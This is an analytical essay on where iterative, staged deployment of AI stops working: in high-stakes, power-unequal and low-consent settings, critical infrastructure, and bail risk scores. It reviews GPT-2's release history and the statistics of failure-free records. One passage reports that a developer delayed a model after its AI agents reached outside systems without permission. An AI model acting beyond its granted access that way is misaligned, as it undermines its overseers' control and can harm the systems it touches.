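# The limits of iterative deployment where stakes are high, power is unequal or consent is weak

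## Iterative deployment and the argument for it

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in steps and using what the developer learns from real use to correct it before the next step. The developer gives a first version to a small group, watches how people use it and what goes wrong, changes the system or the rules for using it, and then gives more people access. If the problems are serious, the developer can stop there or do a rollback, withdrawing a version or restoring an earlier one. A rollback does not help anyone the system has already harmed.

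Iterative deployment usually takes the form of staged release, in which the developer widens access by group, place, model size or capability. A staged release is iterative only if what happens at one stage can change the next. A company that would open its product to one new country a month, whatever happened in the last one, is not learning from its staged release.

Staged release now appears routinely in writing on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists release to limited user groups among the ways a company can reduce risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through software tools, recommends staged rollouts that automatically advance or roll back an update according to preset criteria. Strict criteria also delay useful updates, so the survey proposes reserving them for tools that can do a lot of damage and using looser ones for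 read-only assistants.

Much of the public argument for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and began with a model that OpenAI at first declined to publish.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for spam, phishing, impersonation and fake news, and published a much smaller one. The company called this an experiment, admitted that it was not sure of the decision, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It first promised a sequence of releases in a May update, which introduced the term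 staged release, "the gradual release of a family of models over time". This was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and study the effects of each stage.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the gaps allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside partners did part of that work. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release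 the largest model.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported that readers gave the model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI cited the small gain over the next size down as a reason to release the model. A partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

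That acknowledgement matters because each stage put a model on the internet for anyone to download, so OpenAI could neither see what people did with it nor take it back. In May, it had weighed, among other things, experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe. Its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore rested on a limited view of how people used the models. OpenAI had trained the largest model before the first release, and it used what it learned from the stages to help decide whether to publish the next size, not to fix the models.

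Later writers valued staged release mainly for the time it gave. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models. The same work warns that staged release may not reveal every use, because the developer picks the early users. It suggests that a neutral board choose them instead, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds that a leak can cut the time short. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first on its own servers and later as a download, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage began. She estimates that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

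### From the API to a principle

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, through an API, an interface that lets developers' programs send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. This time the company kept the model itself, so it could monitor its use, change it for everyone at once, or cut off a customer. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that two of its reasons for using an API were that it brought in money for research and that it seemed safer than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted" once harmful applications turn up.

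The best evidence for learning from use comes from this period. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) describes private trials with few users, limits on the volume of use, reviews after incidents, and pilots of limited size and duration whose stated purpose is to learn. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation campaigns, but it caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. These misuses had featured less prominently in its forecasts.

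The same account includes a small example of the full cycle. Past influence operations had relied on people writing long articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 would return. It then ran a pilot of long texts and found that such caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. Studying the model alone would not have settled this, because the question was about what people wanted from it.

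OpenAI drew a general view from this experience in two statements from the following years. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it said that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, so it releases systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses the later prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. The company wanted to deploy weaker versions first so that nobody would face the strong ones with "one shot to get it right".

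By March 2025, OpenAI had declared iterative deployment a principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* justifies it on the grounds that the company, which had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment, now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, in which experience with each one helps make the next one safe. OpenAI's July 2026 report, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, offers a supporting case. The company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. Their use revealed failures that its tests had missed, so the company paused access, made changes and restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but in it the company also admits that its tests fell short.

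### The case at full strength

Testers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of. The public is larger and more varied than any team of testers, so it can find uses for a general-purpose system that the testers did not foresee. OpenAI, for example, had studied misuse since 2018 but still wrongly predicted the mix of misuses it would see with GPT-3. The argument for iterative deployment is that testing before release is useful but misses some dangers, which then appear in use, and that it is better for them to appear among a few people than among millions.

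Iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt. Legislators, schools and employers mostly respond to things they have seen, and few will prepare for a system that a company has only forecast. Releasing a series of modest systems lets them write rules and change habits, in OpenAI's words, "while the stakes are relatively low". If a developer releases nothing until its system is very capable, society has to adapt to the whole change at once.

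The last argument is that people get the benefits earlier. Delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them, such as the patient whose doctor would have caught something or the small firm that could not afford the help it needed. Secrecy also provides less safety than one might hope. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. As Solaiman points out, only the company can study a system that stays wholly inside it, and this concentrates power as well as knowledge. Anyone who objects to release in steps therefore needs to explain what people would learn by waiting, and which people would learn it.

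I find no weak link in this as a general case for general-purpose chatbots with willing users.

### What GPT-2 showed

The sharpest dispute over the argument is about its history. In the March 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had once expected a sudden leap to AGI and so had treated the systems of the day with caution out of proportion to their power. It gave GPT-2 as its example. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected publicly. He co-wrote the 2019 announcement and is the first-named author of the 2022 account, so he knows the events and has a stake in how people remember them. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that the release of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons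 at each step, and that none of this depended on thinking of AGI as a sudden event.

The documents support Brundage on the motive. OpenAI's 2019 announcement bases its reasoning on spam, impersonation and the likelihood that others would copy the model, not on a sudden leap to AGI. A year before the disputed statement, OpenAI itself had given the same account as Brundage, saying that it staged the release, saw no significant misuse, and so gained the confidence to publish the whole model. Brundage slightly overstates his case on the sequence of events. MIT Technology Review reported the May 2019 step as a revision of the company's stance, and the February announcement reads as a decision to withhold the model, with the stages added later.

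The burden of proof depends on how GPT-2's release is interpreted. Brundage said that the new account of the release made concerns look alarmist and required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act on them. If GPT-2 was a false alarm, a developer should want strong proof of danger before holding anything back. If it was a staged release that worked, caution at each step is part of the method. The harmless outcome doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a needless precaution and a sensible one look the same when nothing goes wrong.

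The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, but only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He suspects that the practice is primarily a business decision and that the safety case supports it for now almost by coincidence. He is less convincing when he credits the GPT-2 release with keeping the ability to turn the model off, because OpenAI could withhold only the sizes it had not yet published.

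Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubted the claim of smooth progress. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from the ones before them. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

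### Restricted release when risks grow

OpenAI has always attached conditions to its defence of wide release. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. In the March 2025 statement, OpenAI foresees models whose risks are unacceptable even given their benefits. It says it might test such models in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed rather than the AI itself.

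In 2026 OpenAI began to use this allowance. It attached stronger safeguards to a model with strong cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In September it delayed the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. The new model had become more persistent at its tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, and it accepted that such requirements slow its releases (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

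It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing focus across the field on showing sufficient safety before deployment. This changes the method somewhat, because the developer must now present evidence before each step as well as gather it afterwards. The slogan of learning from use therefore describes less of the work than it did in 2025.

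### Six premises

OpenAI's statements do not list the assumptions behind its safety argument. The following six premises are a reconstruction of what that argument needs, based on the statements and the objections to them.

1. Harms show while exposure is still small.
2. Word of them reaches someone who can act.
3. The harm done meanwhile is limited and repairable.
4. Whoever can correct the system has reason to.
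5. The people exposed have agreed to it, or could refuse.
6. They can contest the system's results, and they can leave.

Harms show up early only if the first users resemble later ones and the current version resembles the next. Trager's doubt about large jumps between models concerns the second condition. Whether the developer learns of harms also depends a good deal on how the model is released. OpenAI could detect misuse of GPT-3, which ran on its own servers, but had to ask others about misuse of GPT-2, which people could run on theirs.

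If the premise about limited harm fails, the developer may still learn everything it hoped to and improve the system for all later users, but somebody will have suffered harm that no one can repair.

Commercial pressure can give developers a motive to correct faults. OpenAI observed in 2022 that customers much preferred the models it had trained to follow their intentions, so making models safer also helped revenue, but it added that this will not always be true. Fully automated copywriting, for example, may suit the person who orders the text but lower the quality of information available to everyone else. Customers harmed by a fault can complain or take their money elsewhere, but when a fault harms other people, the developer has no financial reason to correct it until a court, regulator or newspaper takes an interest.

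The premises so far concern whether the developer learns from release and acts on what it learns, and how much harm that learning causes. Whether people can agree to the risk, contest it or opt out bears on whether anyone may impose it on them at all. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by the technology should have a significant say in how it develops, which is far more than a sign-up page gives them. Solaiman asks that the people most affected have the power to shape these systems or to opt out of them entirely.

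Critics often treat the two matters as one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He also called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Better monitoring and smaller steps would partly address his worry about exposure, but not the charge of experimenting, because a careful experiment on people who never agreed to it is still an experiment on them. Conversely, volunteers may give full and informed consent to a pilot whose results nobody records.

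Still, consent and exit help developers learn from deployment. People who appeal a decision report an error and supply the facts, which they have more reason than anyone to get right. A person's departure is a warning even if they give no explanation. Where people cannot leave, steady usage figures reveal very little, because those who want to leave keep using the system along with those who are satisfied.

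### Three kinds of setting

The premises are less likely to hold in three kinds of setting. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, livelihood or an essential service. In a power-asymmetric setting, the people who run the system can impose its results on people who have little means to resist. In a low-consent setting, the people exposed to a system did not agree to it, could not understand it or could not refuse it.

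High stakes, unequal power and weak consent are separate conditions, though the notorious cases tend to combine them. Elective surgery has high stakes because a mistake can kill, but the patient has consented after hearing the risks and can postpone the operation or look for another surgeon. With an automated parking fine, the authority has the power to set and enforce the penalty, but the stakes are low because the driver loses a modest sum. Consent is weak when a website publishes machine-written text without telling its readers, but little is at stake and nobody holds power over anyone, because a reader who dislikes the page can close it.

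The difference matters because it determines what needs fixing. In the surgical case, the doubtful premise is that harm stays limited and repairable, and a second consent form would not make the harm smaller or easier to repair. Money can undo nearly all the harm of a wrong parking fine, but the driver may not get a hearing, and the authority that collects the fines may have little reason to look for mistakes. A label could solve most of the website's problem. An automated system that wrongly stops a family's welfare payments has all of these problems, because the family loses its income, the agency makes the decision, and the family has no other agency to apply to.

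## Rare, delayed and spreading failures in critical infrastructure

A family whose welfare payments stop will know within days, but failures in power grids, water supply, aviation and nuclear plants can go unnoticed for much longer. Some are so rare that a small release probably won't reveal them, some do their damage slowly, and some can happen only when many machines are connected. These failures bear on the first premise of iterative deployment, that harms appear while exposure is still small.

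### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a developer gives a system to n people, that each of them has the same probability p of suffering some serious harm, and that one person's luck has no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody suffers it is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

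Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on an event's probability after n independent trials without the event.

If 10,000 people use a system without trouble, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the developer then opens the system to 100 million people, harm at that rate would affect 30,000 of them. The true number may be zero, but a developer with only the record of the first 10,000 users cannot tell a harmless system from one that will injure tens of thousands of people.

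The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a trial would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the system is safe with 95% probability. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the system was to be safe before the trial began.

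The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. The rule of three gives the same result, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million. Covering that distance would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021). If one person dies in that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the fleet needs about 435 million miles, although four or five deaths would be expected over that distance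 with human drivers.

Aviation has a far harder target. American and European rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be one in a billion or less per flight hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in a 1993 paper that nobody could gain strong confidence in such a figure before an aircraft entered service, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument in another paper that year. As Bishop and colleagues summarise the argument, engineers cannot convincingly show that complex software has no faults, and it is not feasible to do enough testing to show that the remaining faults are rare enough. A system can therefore pass every feasible test and still fall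 well short of the requirement.

Other evidence can reduce the amount of road testing needed. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles falls to 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, which is a strong assumption.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that this uncertainty weakens the case for deploying. They imagine a generous programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked by 10 million miles of road tests. It would still miss a substantial share of the events that happen once in 100 million miles.

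One such hazard would hardly matter, but there may be many. Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each occurring once in 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles, about 370 will not yet have occurred. Even if engineers have perfectly fixed the other 630, the remaining hazards will together cause an incident about once every 270,000 miles.

### Harm that takes time to appear

The rule of three assumes that all the harm has already happened by the time the developer counts it. This is often false for infrastructure. A program that runs a city's pumps slightly too hard will wear them out early, but this month's water supply will look normal.

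When harm is delayed, the number of people exposed before it shows depends much more on how fast the system spreads relative to the delay than on the size of the first group. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 people, the number doubles every week, and the harm takes ten weeks to show. When the first cases appear, the system has reached 1,000 × 2^10 people, or about a million. If the developer then needs two weeks to confirm the cause and decide what to do, the number reaches 4 million. If the number had doubled only once in ten weeks, the system would have reached only 2,000 people when the first cases appeared.

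Meanwhile the developer's record looks better than it is. By week nine, half a million people have used the system with no reported harm, and the rule of three seems to put the rate below 0.0006%. But the harm takes ten weeks to appear, and nobody has used the system for that long, so no trial is complete. If no harm is reported in week ten either, the developer will have 1,000 complete trials and an upper bound of 0.3%, which would allow for about 3,000 victims among the million people it has reached by then. A developer that suspects slow harms should therefore count only the people who have used the system for long enough. But it will not know how long is enough for a harm that nobody has thought of, and longer gaps between stages have their own drawbacks.

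The developer can shorten the wait by counting events that happen sooner than the harm. Koopman and Wagner want companies to investigate near misses as well as accidents, as aviation does, because near misses are usually far more common and companies can correct their causes before anyone is hurt. This method works only if the events counted are correlated with the harm. Makers of self-driving cars have long recorded how often a human driver takes over from the software, but Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning and not for supporting a claim about safety.

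### Confidence bootstrapping

Engineers have a partial answer to these problems, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. They estimate how likely a system is to get through the next stage of operation without an accident, given that it has got through the previous ones, rather than trying to prove that it is safe for its whole life. If the probability is high enough, the operator may run the next stage, and completing it without an accident supports running a longer stage after that.

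The calculation starts with a probability P, held before launch, that the system contains no dangerous fault at all. With probability 1 − P it does contain one, and nobody knows how often the fault will cause an accident. The system has now run for some time without an accident, and the operator wants to run it for k times as long again. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record so far. The operator's confidence in the next stage is then

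[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Since x is unknown, the method uses whichever value gives the lowest confidence. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, x is about 0.69 and the confidence is 94%. The most worrying fault is therefore a moderately bad one, because a severe fault would probably have shown up already and a very mild one will probably stay hidden through the next stage. The moderate fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, but has only about a 16% chance of staying hidden through the next stage.

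The bounds on the next stage depend heavily on P, the operator's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". An operator who wants 95% confidence in a stage as long as the whole record so far must have started out 82% sure that there was no such fault. For a stage five times as long, the figure is 92%. For one a hundred times as long, it is 95%, so the clean record has added practically nothing.

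The operator must then convert the permitted amount of use into time. With k = 5 and a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident justify another ten. If the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, each coming month uses up more of the allowance, and a year without an accident justifies only about another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues consider a fleet that runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. When the expansion starts, the period for which the operator has 95% confidence drops to 10 months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps that period above 15 months.

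The same reasoning applies when use doubles every week, as in the earlier example. Total use to date then doubles every week too, so an allowance of five times the past total runs out after about 2.6 weeks, when the total has grown sixfold. This is true however long the system has been running, so harm that takes ten weeks to show will always appear after the allowance has run out.

### Changed software and unrepresentative data

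Confidence bootstrapping assumes that the probability of failure stays the same from one stage to the next. Iterative deployment breaks this assumption every time the developer corrects the system, because the failure-free record belongs to the old version. A developer that retrains a model after each stage may never have a long record for any version that people use.

Bishop and colleagues argue that the old version's record still counts if the developer can show convincingly that a change did not make the system less safe. At worst, the record then gives too pessimistic an estimate of the new version's safety. They add that developers cannot assume this with machine learning, because a series of repairs may push the failure rate up and down without any lasting improvement.

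*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old safety record is worth when a self-driving system moves to an easier setting, where adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new setting alone, confidence that the system meets its safety target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and adding more of them hardly helps. The gain is useful but small for so much experience, and it depends on having good reasons to think that the new setting is easier.

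Unrepresentative data cause the same problem even when the software doesn't change. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance, and point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where the later fleet will run. Early stages are the most affected because they are small and tend to be easy, since a sensible operator starts in the mildest conditions it can find. This caution protects people during the first stage but makes its results a poorer guide to the second.

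Safety assessments also depend on how operators record failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. The distinction is just as important in a power station, where a false alarm can cause a needless shutdown that costs money, while a missed danger may destroy the plant.

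Some safety engineers reject iterative deployment on public roads. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk at a seminar on testing safety-critical systems, argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that relying on arguments that a system is probably perfect does too. It makes the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. The slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". The talk proposes building up the safety case in steps instead of increasing the amount of driving in steps.

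The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bishop and colleagues themselves say that a substantial chance of having no faults is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for the control software of self-driving cars. They recommend their method for the whole life of systems such as mine trucks and driverless metro trains, but only for the earliest period of a consumer car. Even in that period, one accident removes all the confidence the method has built up. Both sides rely on what engineers know before the first vehicle enters service. For a large neural network controlling part of a grid, P would be hard to defend at any useful level, and a developer that simply picked a figure would be assuming the conclusion.

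### What experts think of staged deployment

Some people who study general-purpose AI share these doubts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks such as disruption of critical sectors. One was to deploy powerful models in stages.

Supporters said that staged deployment could reveal unforeseen problems on a small scale and give developers time to adapt their safeguards. Several noted that other industries already work this way. Others replied that some risks emerge only at larger scale or with more varied users, and that bad actors could wait for the full release before attempting anything serious. Several thought staged deployment less useful for a model that anyone would eventually be able to download. Individual respondents worried that early access would favour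 some people over others, and that a first stage without problems would create false assurance.

Staged deployment is not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. Depending on the type of risk, 70–91% of respondents agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it effectively, and 62–87% said the same of independent audits before deployment. Its absence from the list is only weak evidence against staged deployment, because just a quarter of the 303 people invited responded, and only about eight of them specialised in critical infrastructure. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised them. Incident reporting, which had the most support, is also part of what makes a staged release informative.

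The two objections about scale and patient attackers are harder to answer with better monitoring, and infrastructure is where they matter most.

### When failures are linked

Parts of power, water, aviation and nuclear systems can fail together because they share weather, fuel, software and one another's load, so the rule of three, which treats each user as a separate trial, does not fit them. When a power line fails, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and fail too. In August 2003, a fault in an Ohio utility's alarm software left its operators unaware that they were losing lines, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

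Testing a system at many sites provides less evidence when the sites share the same conditions. An operator that runs a new controller at 10,000 substations through one mild winter has still tested it in only one winter. If a storm severe enough to expose the controller's fault comes on average once in twenty years, a one-year pilot has a 5% chance of including it and a five-year pilot about a 23% chance. Adding substations to the pilot does not improve these odds. When the storm comes, it may hit every site at once.

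Staged release is still very good at catching some faults. A clear recent example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent on 19 July 2024 to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update made machines crash, many of them again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they needed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

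CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program and try them on a few machines first. The faulty file was a different kind of update, containing information for recognising new attacks, and it went to everyone at once. The company had a reason to release it this way, because customers remain open to attack while they wait for protection. But after the crash, it said it would release such files in stages too.

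The case is strong evidence for staged release because the fault was immediate, visible and common. Even if only one machine in a hundred had crashed, a first group of 300 would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem within minutes. Delaying the wider release by an hour would have reduced customers' protection only slightly compared with what they lost. No AI model caused the crash, but an AI system that failed in the same obvious way would be just as easy to catch.

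Some faults, by contrast, appear only in a large release. Suppose a program advises factories and office buildings when to draw power. If a hundred customers use it, its advice doesn't affect the price or the load on the grid. But a million customers may all draw power in the same cheap hour and cause a surge. The results from the first hundred would show no fault because the surge depends on many customers acting together, so the operator would have to look for this risk in a simulation of the whole grid.

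Attacks undermine the reasoning in another way, because an attacker can find a weakness during the pilot, keep it secret and wait to use it until the system controls something worth attacking. The survey's respondents made this point about bad actors in general. A year without an attack on a small pilot may show only that the pilot was a poor target. The rule of three assumes a constant rate of failure, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk in the year after expansion.

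### Official guidance

Public authorities have mostly responded by limiting the damage an AI system's failure can do. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as valves, turbines and circuit breakers. The agencies ask operators to consider whether a task needs AI at all, to test the system before connecting it to live equipment, to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

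The US Department of Energy's *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) covers unintended failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and tampering in the supply chain. The unintended failures include models failing in conditions unlike those in their training data. A record heatwave creates such conditions when an electricity grid has the least spare capacity.

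The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. They start from the engineering principles that nuclear plants already follow, and weigh a proposed use by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. Software that sorts maintenance reports therefore calls for much less scrutiny than software that could move a control rod.

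An operator who can override the AI and run the plant without it has less need to know in advance how it will fail, though these measures don't make rare failures appear any sooner. In terms of the six premises, the guidance allows for harms that may not show early and is meant to keep them limited and repairable. This works as long as the operator notices the failure in time and the manual controls still function. After years of smooth running, staff may be out of practice at using those controls.

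### What a safety case adds

A safety case provides evidence that a clean record cannot. It states what the system may do and under what conditions, identifies the hazards, and explains why the design, tests and protective equipment keep each hazard acceptably unlikely. According to Bishop and colleagues, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence that software developers worked to a high standard, as well as independent checks that include statistical testing. For software design faults, Western aviation regulators accept proof that the developers followed approved practices, without requiring a statistical argument as well.

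Engineers can make an otherwise untestable reliability requirement testable by dividing the task among several protective systems. Suppose a reactor has two different shutdown systems, and each fails on one demand in 10,000. By the rule of three, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free tests to support that figure for one system, which is a lot of work but possible. If the systems fail independently, both will fail on only one demand in 100 million, a rate too low for anyone to test directly.

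The calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If 1% of the first system's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the two will fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. At Fukushima in 2011, for example, one tsunami knocked out most of the plant's backup generators. AI makes independence harder to judge, because a monitor and the system it checks may have learned from the same data and miss the same hazards. Bishop and colleagues note that engineers cannot measure a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular vehicle it protects.

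The tests may also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor of nuclear protection software who is not sure that successive tests are independent. If the assessor gives the software some chance of having no faults, each further success raises confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. But confidence levels off at a limit set by the assessor's initial beliefs. If the assessor rules out faultless software, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, because one explanation of such a run is that the tests keep repeating each other.

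A safety case can mislead its readers by stating a conclusion more firmly than the argument deserves. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that an expert can rarely be certain that a claim about safety is true. Strigini (2025) shows in one line how much this matters. Suppose that a safety case puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million per mission, and that its readers have 10% doubt about the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in 100. The figure they should believe is

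90% × 10^−7 + 10% × 10^−2 ≈ 10^−3

or about one in 1,000. The doubt accounts for almost all of the risk, and making the main argument's figure smaller would hardly change the result. Ten per cent is not an extravagant doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that regulators had approved before two of them crashed, as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

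The people who write safety cases also have interests of their own. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that sharing safety cases with regulators would work best for concrete dangers such as damage to infrastructure. Others expected companies to treat the case as a form to fill in, or to hide its weak parts by calling them proprietary. A safety case should spare regulators from having to take the company's word, but it can't do that if they cannot see the evidence for its claims.

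Strigini suggests two ways to reduce the effect of doubt about a safety argument. The analysts can support a weaker claim with separate evidence, so that if the main argument fails, they can still defend a risk of, say, one in 10,000. If that fallback is sound, 10% doubt about the main argument leaves a risk of about one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. The operator can also run the system under strict monitoring. Each period without surprises makes it less likely that the main argument was wrong. A surprise counts against the argument even if it harms nobody, so the operator has to decide before each stage which events the safety case rules out, and stop the expansion if one of them happens.

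## Criminal justice: learning from incomplete records

A grid operator at least knows after a blackout that something has failed, but courts and police can make grave mistakes without finding out, because a wrong decision often prevents the event that would have exposed it. The second premise of iterative deployment, that someone who can act learns of a harm, is therefore doubtful in criminal justice even when the harm is common and immediate.

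### Bail and selective labels

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial or hold them in jail, often by setting bail they cannot pay. Some courts give the judge a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime.

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, release 700 and detain 300. Of the 700, 140 miss court or commit a crime, so the records show 140 mistaken releases. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have behaved if released. The judges may have needlessly detained 50 people who would have come to court and committed no crime, or 200, and the records would be the same in both cases.

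Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when data contain an outcome only for people who received one particular decision. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that evaluators have to judge a new system on data produced by the decisions they hope to improve.

A developer who revises a risk score after each stage of deployment will see when the score wrongly rated a defendant safe, but not when it wrongly rated a defendant dangerous and the judge detained them. The simplest way to reduce the recorded errors is therefore to detain more people. If the score leads judges to detain nearly all defendants of a certain kind, the developer will have almost no data for the next version on how such people behave when free, so a mistake about them can last indefinitely.

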